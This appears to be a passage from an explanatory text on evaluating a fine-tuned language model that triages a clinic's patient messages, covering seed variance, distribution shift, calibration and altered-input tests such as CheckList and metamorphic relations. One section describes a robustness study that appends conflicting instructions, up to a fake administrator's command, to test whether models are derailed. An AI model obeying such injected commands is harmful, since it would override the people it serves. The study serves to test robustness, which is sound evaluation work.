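Everything so far concerns one set of weights. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. If the engineer repeated the same fine-tuning with another seed, they would get a somewhat different model. It might score 940 again and still behave differently from the first on messages unlike those in the test set.

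In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer varied between runs. On held-out pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

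McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In one group of pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Word matching usually gives the right answer on MNLI, so the training data did little to favour models that had learned grammar, and chance determined how far each model relied on the shortcut.

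D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Some runs produce a sound model and others don't, and the ordinary held-out score doesn't show which are which. This differs from a shortcut that always works in the training data, which will lead to an unsound model in every run.

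One of their examples is close to the clinic's situation. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values. The copies differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but very different calibration on the new one.

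Randomness in pre-training also makes models differ. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's ordinary test score was a poor predictor of it. In a second task, on pronouns, models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar results. The clinic therefore can't learn how a base model from another pre-training run would have behaved by fine-tuning its own with more seeds.

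None of these studies used a present-day language model, but more recent work shows that seeds still matter. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, adapted with a form of LoRA, that seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew, with a gain equivalent to 14 test items in 1,000. When the researchers retrained it with three new seeds, the averages for the four training-set sizes were within one item of each other. Models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 items.

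In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), rerunning the training with three seeds overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They estimated that confirming a difference of 6.3 points between two training methods would take about 11 seeds per method, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Their results may be noisier than the clinic's. Other behaviour, such as the language in which the model reasoned, barely changed between seeds, so a model that is stable on one measure may not be stable on another.

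Few developers run such checks on large models, which Itzhak and colleagues attribute to cost. LoRA makes the checks affordable for a small dataset like the clinic's. Five runs would show whether 940 is typical, and the messages on which the five models disagree would show the nurses where the training data doesn't settle the answer. Agreement is less informative because all five models inherit the same base model's errors.

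Running 50 seeds and keeping the best gains little when most of the variation between runs comes from the choice of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the test-set error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the researchers estimated that the true error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.21. The 15% of runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on test data. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points and nearly all of it reflected real differences between runs, so a validation set could at least help the developer avoid a bad one.

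### Accuracy under distribution shift

A held-out score measures how well a model performs on messages from the same source as the training data. The clinic may later receive different kinds of messages, for example if it takes over another practice or a new virus causes new complaints. Fine-tuning can make a model better on familiar messages but worse on these new ones.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with training only a new output layer. They used ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

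| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

This example, simplified from theirs, shows the mechanism. Suppose a model computes $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are pre-trained features and $v$ is the new output layer. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pre-training has already found good features, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so setting $v = 2$ makes the model correct. But $x_2$ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples.

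If the developer trains only $v$, then $v$ rises to 2 and the model is right for every input. If the developer trains everything, starting from $v = 0$, then $v$ and $b_1$ both grow until their product is 2, which happens at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.6$. Meanwhile $b_2$ stays at 1, because none of the fine-tuning examples affect it. The model now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but it computes $1.25x_2$ instead of $2x_2$. Fine-tuning has distorted the features, in the sense that it adjusted one of them and the output layer to each other but left the other feature unchanged.

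This also explains the third row of the table. If $v$ is already close to 2 when full fine-tuning begins, the features hardly need to change. In one experiment, this two-step method changed the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

The advantage of training only the output layer depends on good pre-trained features and a large shift. With a weaker base model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted data, against 66% for the output layer alone. Full fine-tuning also did better on the two test sets that closely matched the training data. Even with the best stopping point chosen on the shifted data itself, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the output layer alone.

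It is uncertain how far this applies to the clinic. Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to an output layer that starts from random or zero weights. A language model that answers with the word "urgent" can use its existing output layer, which should reduce the distortion. LoRA also starts from an exact copy of the base model.

The evidence from language models is mixed:

- *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models an artificial language and tested them on five others, each further from the first. Fine-tuned models and models that had only seen examples in the prompt did about equally well, and both did well only on the nearest language.
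- In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), models fine-tuned to classify film reviews with one prompt format stayed accurate with two others, whereas merely prompted models had lost accuracy on one of them.
- *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) altered the inputs to programming models. The average relative loss in performance was 78.2% for the base models and 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

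Fine-tuning helped in the last two cases, but the shifts were mild because only the presentation of the task changed. These results are weak evidence of whether fine-tuning would help with new symptoms or a different patient population.

The clinic can find out by labelling a few hundred messages from another practice and running both models on them. As with the Spanish messages, if only the adapted model does worse, that would suggest fine-tuning is the cause. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reports that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights has worked as a remedy for the image model CLIP. This is easy to try with LoRA, because $W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}BA$ is halfway between the two models. The clinic can then check whether it helps on validation messages from both practices.

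### Calibration

The nurses want to use the model's probabilities to decide which messages to check by hand, which works only if the model is well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) assesses calibration using the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it chose. With two labels, confidence is never below 50%.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin:

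$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here are invented figures for the adapted model's 1,000 messages:

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 | 55% | 0 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 40 | 85% | 30 | 75% | 10 points |
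| 90–100% | 900 | 99% | 873 | 97% | 2 points |

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{20(0) + 20(0.05) + 20(0.05) + 40(0.10) + 900(0.02)}{1000} = 0.024$$

The model is overconfident by 2.4 points on average. The largest gap in the table, at 80–90%, is less certain because 30 correct out of 40 gives an interval of 60% to 86%, which includes the stated 85%. The two-point gap in the bottom row is much better established because it is based on 900 messages. It also matters most in practice, since nurses who check only the 100 messages with confidence below 90% will catch 33 of the 60 errors and miss the other 27.

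ECE does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right on 94% of messages and reported 94% confidence for every one would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which messages to check. The Brier score is worth reporting too because it rewards this separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

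Overconfidence of this kind has a cheap remedy called temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$. With two labels, if $z$ is the difference between the logits of the chosen label and the other one, the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it towards 100%. The developer picks the $T$ that makes the correct labels in the validation set most probable. For the clinic, $T = 1.3$ would turn 99% into 97%, 85% into 79% and 75% into 70%, all close to the accuracies in the table. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of an image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% and that of a news article classifier from 8.0% to 4.1%.

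Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label, so accuracy stays at 94%. With two labels, it doesn't change the order of the messages by confidence either, so the 100 least certain messages will be the same as before, with the same 33 errors among them. The clinic does get a better estimate of how many errors remain in the other messages.

The right value of $T$ may also change with the data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes fitted temperatures as highly specific to one dataset. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which adapts models to make decisions, found that temperatures fitted on its calibration set did not always suit its test set. Its developers therefore never used a $T$ below 1, so that a bad fit could not make the model more confident. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration also tends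 to deteriorate under distribution shift.

### How fine-tuning changes confidence

If the clinic starts from a model that already follows instructions, the model was probably overconfident before the clinic adapted it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pre-trained models with their instruction-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the instruction-trained models' chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The two changes together raised ECE from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

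Instruction-trained models remained worse calibrated than their pre-trained versions even when asked to state their confidence, whether as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". They were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining, which is useful for developers who get only text from a closed model.

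Further fine-tuning on a specific task has less predictable effects. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that it frequently leads to overconfidence because models overfit the new data. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, the best temperatures for Gemma 4 were instead much closer to 1 after fine-tuning, so the raw probabilities needed less correction.

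*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) made the broadest comparison, covering 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 ways of computing confidence. Fine-tuning made confidence scores less useful in 112 combinations and more useful in 104. The scores got significantly worse in about 20% of all combinations and significantly better in about 22%. The researchers could not predict from a model's behaviour before fine-tuning whether its scores would improve or worsen.

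That study measured how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, which is slightly different from ECE, and its models wrote text instead of choosing between two labels. But the nurses rely on this ranking when they check the least certain messages first, and temperature scaling can't repair it. The clinic should therefore measure both ECE and the ranking after fine-tuning, and again after every retraining. Even an extra pass through the same training data may change them. In one case in the study, the ranking score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is random, fell by 0.29 between one pass and the next.

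## Altering inputs and observing outputs

Even when the model correctly labels one of the clinic's 1,000 held-out patient messages, the clinic doesn't know whether the model would have given the same label if the patient had a different name, or a different one if the patient had mentioned a stiff neck. The simplest way to find out is to edit the message and run the model again. This requires only the model's text outputs, and many of these tests don't require knowing the correct label.

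### One test from start to finish

The clinic can start with patients' names, which shouldn't affect urgency.

1. State an expectation. Replacing a patient's first name should leave the label as it was.
2. Choose the change. The engineer replaces each name with another that is common among people of the same sex. Swapping Mary for Mark would also change the patient's apparent sex, which can matter medically, so a changed label would be hard to interpret.
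3. Generate the altered inputs. A short program replaces the name in 300 held-out messages and leaves everything else alone.
4. Run the model on both versions of each message, with the same settings.
5. Count the violations, here the pairs with two different labels.
6. Read the failures. A nurse checks whether the edit really was irrelevant and which of the two labels is right.

The usual count is the flip rate, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as the share of altered inputs on which the model's answer differs from its original answer. If $f(x_i)$ is the label for message $i$ and $x_i'$ is the altered message, then

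$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of messages with } f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)}{n}$$

In the invented clinic, 12 of the 300 labels (4%) flip, with a Wilson interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. There are only two labels, so if the name is irrelevant, the engineer can know that exactly one answer in each of the 12 pairs is wrong without knowing which one.

Accuracy can hide these errors completely. If the swap turns six correct labels into wrong ones and six wrong labels into correct ones, accuracy on the 300 messages stays the same. In a real case described in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), the edit replaced words in science questions with words that people often confuse with them. Average accuracy hardly changed for any of the models tested, but around fifty answers changed for each.

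Published flip rates for medical questions are higher than the clinic's. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. They prefixed each question with a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", using six combinations of race and sex. The answer differed from the one without the prefix in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Even for the most stable model, MedGemma 27B, 16.0% of answers changed. Some of these flips may be reasonable, because sex is sometimes medically relevant and the program used 45 whenever a question didn't open with an age, even for a case about a newborn.

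### When nothing flips

Suppose the engineer next changes the greeting in 300 messages and no label flips. The true flip rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent messages is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

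Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 messages, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At 200 messages a day, that would mean two patients a day whose place in the queue depends on how they greet the doctor. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the engineer would need 3,000 messages without a flip.

### Tests in which the answer should change

A model that labels every message "not urgent" would pass both of these tests, so the clinic also needs tests in which the answer should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool with three types of test.

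| Type | What the developer does | Example for the clinic | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | Writes short, simple inputs with known answers, all aimed at one ability | "My chest pain has gone. Please renew my hay fever tablets." (not urgent) | A wrong label |
| Invariance test | Changes something irrelevant in an existing input | Replaces "Dear Dr Patel" with "Hi" | A changed label |
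| Directional test | Changes something relevant in an existing input | Adds "My tongue is swelling up" | A lower probability of urgency |

Only the minimum functionality test needs labels. The other two compare the model's answers with each other, so the clinic can run them on any stored messages, including ones that no nurse has read.

The developer also needs to decide how large a change in the output counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A model whose probability of "urgent" falls from 52% to 48% has changed its answer but would still pass their test, so their failure rates can understate how often answers change.

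To help developers think of tests, CheckList arranges them in a grid. The columns are the three test types and the rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names, typos, the order of events, and who did what to whom. For the clinic, the row for the order of events would include "I had chest pain last year" and "I have had chest pain since this morning". Developers can use templates to produce many cases at once. The engineer could write "I {have, don't have, used to have} {symptom}" and fill the second gap with 100 symptoms, which gives 300 messages.

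The grid seems to help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to spend two hours testing a fine-tuned model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model found many faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

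### What CheckList found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that rate a text as positive, negative or neutral. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The edited texts were tweets to airlines. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
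| Replace a place name (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name (invariance) | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters (invariance) | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are lame" (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar (minimum functionality) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

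These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably handle most of these sentences, but the contrast with the held-out scores is still instructive. BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation but failed 84.8% of the simple sentences in the last row. Real reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion that the short sentences lack, so a model can often get a review right without interpreting the negation correctly.

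The two research models also failed on different inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned both on a second task, recognising when two questions mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on held-out pairs and RoBERTa 91.3%. They then wrote pairs such as "What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent?" and the same question with "after" in place of "before". BERT got all of these pairs wrong and RoBERTa got them all right. The fine-tuning data was the same, so the difference may come from the base models. It may also be partly chance, since McCoy and colleagues found large differences of this kind between fine-tuned copies of a single base model.

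### Small edits that change the correct label

Adding "My tongue is swelling up" to a message is a crude change that even a weak model may notice, but a person can write subtler ones. Suppose a mother writes that her son has a rash that fades when she presses a glass against it. Changing "fades" to "doesn't fade" makes the message an emergency, because a rash that doesn't fade can be a sign of meningitis. The two messages share nearly every word, so a model that reacts mainly to "rash" will get one of them wrong.

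*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs within a small distance of one original test input, together with their correct labels, most of which differ from the label of the original input. Experts judge what counts as a small distance. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every input right, including the original.

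Gardner and colleagues had experts write contrast sets for ten existing datasets. On film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT fell from 93.8% on the original texts to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not simply make the reviews harder.

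For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 200 edited messages would take the clinic's nurses between three and ten hours. The nurses shouldn't look at the model's answers while they write, because their edits would tend to target that model's weaknesses, making the set less useful for testing the next one. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary between labels is in the wrong place, but a model can pass and still have the boundary wrong somewhere nearby.

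Experts aren't always needed to write counterfactual edits, which show what a text would have been if its correct label had been different. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers $0.65 per film review to make a positive review negative or a negative one positive. The workers had to keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

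They then trained several kinds of model on 1,700 original reviews. A simple word-counting classifier was 80% accurate on original test reviews but 51% accurate on the edited ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned, for instance, to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had seldom changed these words, because a film's genre doesn't determine whether a reviewer liked it. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%, and the researchers suggest that its pre-training on more varied text may explain the smaller drop.

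That protection didn't extend to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. There, a BERT model fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs and 54.3% on pairs in which workers had edited the first sentence. Training on edited examples helped in both tasks. The clinic could do the same, provided it never trains on edits of its test messages.

Two workers who edited the same review often changed different words, and their edits overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Many different small edits would therefore change a message's label, and testing a model on one edit leaves the others untested.

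### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers met a similar problem long before language models. They often can't check a program's output because nobody knows the right answer, but they may know how two outputs should relate. A program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7.31 and −7.31, whatever that result is. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

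$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

A metamorphic test checks a rule that if the inputs stand in relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs should stand in relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. In the name test, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is "the same message with another first name" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is "the same label". Invariance and directional tests are both metamorphic tests, but the general form also covers rules with more than two inputs. For example, if the model rates message A as more urgent than message B, it should still do so after the engineer adds the same irrelevant sentence to both.

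Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and an open model called Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. An overall figure therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester picked, so two developers can compare their figures only if they ran the same relations.

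The researchers also had correct labels for the original inputs, so they could compare held-out testing with altering inputs. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made much the same mistake on both versions. Held-out testing catches these errors, but altering inputs misses them. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, a problem found only by altering the input. The clinic therefore has good reason to use both methods.

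A violation can also occur by chance when a model's answers vary from run to run. Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. About 62% failed in most runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. The clinic can reduce this problem by always taking the more probable label instead of sampling one at random.

### Running the same suite on the base model

When an ordinary program fails a test, the failure usually leads the engineer to a particular place in the code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for a language model, where the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the developer never saw. The clinic can at least find out which round of training to suspect. It runs the same altered messages through the base model, with a plain prompt, and compares the flips message by message. Here are invented results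 for three changes, each made to 300 messages:

| Change | Only the base flips | Both flip | Only the adapted model flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another first name | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| "Sent from my phone" added at the end | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| One typo in each sentence | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Changing the name in a message flips the adapted model's output in 12 cases, and the base model's output also flips in nine of them. Most of this sensitivity was therefore probably there before the clinic adapted the model. The engineer could add copies of training messages with different names to the training data, or try a different base model.

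By contrast, the phone line flips the adapted model's output on 21 messages and the base model's on three. Nineteen messages flip only the adapted model and one flips only the base. An exact version of McNemar's test, which was also used for accuracy, gives a p-value of about 0.00004 for this split. Fine-tuning very likely introduced this sensitivity, so the engineer should look at the training messages. Perhaps people who wrote from their phones in the evening were more often seriously ill, and the model learned to use the phone line as a shortcut.

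Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to typos. Adding typos flips the base model's output on 30 messages and the adapted model's on 10. An engineer who tested only the adapted model would see a flip rate of 3.3% and might blame the fine-tuning for it.

Different prompts for the base model might produce different flips, so it is worth trying two or three. A base model that gives nearly every message the same label will rarely flip, which makes the adapted model look worse by comparison than it is. The engineer should therefore also check the base model's accuracy.

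The suite remains useful after the first comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues designed theirs to run on any model, and Cho and colleagues propose rerunning metamorphic tests automatically whenever a developer changes the training, the prompt or the model. The clinic would therefore rerun its suite after every retraining and before any switch to a new base model.

### Changes of increasing severity

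Each change described so far has a single strength, but patients' spelling ranges from flawless to barely legible. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) varies the strength of its changes to show where a model begins to fail. Its framework alters 100 grade-school mathematics problems in seven ways, each at five levels.

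Six of the seven families leave the correct answer unchanged. They reword the problem, add typos and other noise, disrupt the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the text with inessential material, or append conflicting instructions. Those instructions range from a mild "perhaps" at level 1 to a fake administrator's command at level 5. The seventh family makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to point this out. Its five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, such as one with missing information or an impossible premise, not degrees of severity.

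A language model wrote the altered problems. It doesn't always deliver the severity it was asked for, so Golsefid measured the result. For most families the measure was the share of the text that had changed:

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts. Adding 100 characters to a 100-character problem gives $M = 100$ and $T = 300$, so $m_i$ is 0.33. A text generated for level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2.

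The framework then reports three measures. Accuracy is the average of the scores $c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one (unanswerable problems can also earn partial scores). Stability is the same average, but weighted by how much the text changed:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

If a model solves a problem with 10% of its text changed and fails one with 40% changed, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. The third measure, the collapse point, is the lowest level of change at which the model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered problems.

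Golsefid tested four models, all well behind the current frontier. The table lists each model's stability, then its collapse point if it had one.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472, level 2 |
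| Layout | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683, level 1 | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648, level 3 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871, level 5 | 0.740, level 5 | 0.692, level 2 | 0.561, level 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 0.695, level 3 | 0.662, level 3 | 0.709, level 3 | 0.768, level 5 |

The two strongest models handled every change to wording, layout and context, but the performance of all four fell sharply when instructions conflicted. Three of the four flagged only 7–8% of problems with impossible premises and mostly calculated an answer to the rest. The fourth, Phi-4-mini, was the weakest at mathematics but flagged 47%.

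Models also have different weak points, which their overall ability doesn't predict. Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o mini collapse at the first level but barely affected Phi-4-mini. A clinic whose patients write long, rambling messages would want to know this before choosing between the two models.

"Stability" is a slightly misleading name because the measure rewards correct answers, not unchanged ones. A problem that Phi-4-mini gets wrong both before and after a change lowers its stability, even though the outcome hasn't changed. Each figure is best compared with the first row of the table.

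The clinic could build a similar ladder for typos, with errors in 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of words. It should find the collapse point by counting the urgent messages the model catches, not by measuring overall accuracy. If the model catches 80 out of 100 urgent messages without added typos, the collapse point is the first level at which it catches fewer than 64. Overall accuracy could miss the collapse because the threshold would be about 75%, and with one urgent message in ten, a model that labels everything "not urgent" is still 90% accurate.

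### Test cases written by language models

A program can swap names, but rewording a message requires a person or another language model. Using a model is cheap, and *AutoTestForge* (2025) does so to automate the whole CheckList procedure. However, some rewrites wrongly change the message's meaning. If a rewrite changes "can't feel my arm" to "have a sore arm", a flipped label is correct.

Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to make their more complex edits and didn't check them systematically beforehand. When they later read more than 900 violations from all 36 relations, only 62% were real faults in the tested model. The most common cause of a false alarm was an edit that changed too much or too little. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind that study, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

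Programs that alter text can also change its meaning by mistake. Tran built a library of 68 changes and had a language model judge whether the altered texts still meant the same as the originals. The model judged that formatting changes kept the meaning every time, while word changes, such as typos and synonyms, kept it in 74% of cases.

Filtering helps a good deal. Golsefid ran 5,673 generated problems through automatic checks, such as whether every number had been kept and whether the new text still implied the old one. The checks rejected 1,200 problems (21%). *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a language model to look for errors in rewritten test prompts. The checker caught 898 of 900 cases in which another model had deliberately inserted a mistake, though accidental mistakes may be harder to spot. The researchers tuned the checker to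 flag anything doubtful, so it presumably discards some good cases too.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. One model proposes possible shortcuts, such as the presence of the word "never", each as a small program that detects it. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The program checks that the feature is gone, a different model checks the label, and GPT-4o gets feedback on every rejected edit so that it can try again.

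Ravuru and Srivastava used these edits on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the same sentence pairs. BERT depended on nine of the ten features tested and RoBERTa on six. A model therefore may not depend on a feature that predicts the label in its training data, and testing whether it does requires removing the feature and observing the output.

Edits meant to change the correct label seem to be harder for language models. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2020 that automating these edits mostly requires a model that can already do the task. Purkayastha and colleagues asked each of their six medical models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular other answer correct, and then to answer the new version. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded, although MedGemma succeeded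 in 63.3% of its own. The test was hard because the target was the first other answer on the list, and some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Language models also judged the attempts, with no clinician involved. Still, the clinic should have its nurses, rather than a language model, make edits like the one about the rash.

The clinic can use a language model to reword messages and have a nurse check a sample of the rewrites. Suppose 30 of 300 reworded messages flip, an apparent flip rate of 10%. The nurse reads all 30 pairs and finds that 11 of the rewrites changed the medical content, which leaves 19 real flips. The 270 messages that didn't flip need checking too, since some of those rewrites will also be faulty. The nurse reads 50 of them and finds that five are invalid, so about 27 of the 270 are probably invalid. That leaves roughly 262 valid tests and a flip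 rate of about 7%.

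## What altered-input tests can and cannot show

When the engineer gave 300 patient messages new first names, the invented clinic's model changed its label on 12 of them. This could mean that the model's urgency labels depend on the patient's name, but some labels might have changed without any edit, and some edits might have been faulty.

### Flips without an edit

A language model can give different answers to the same input even when it always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

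The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The reply to one person therefore depends slightly on how many others are using the server. The engineers wrote code that keeps the order fixed, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

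*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. The clinic should run the original and altered inputs on the same machine with the same batch size.

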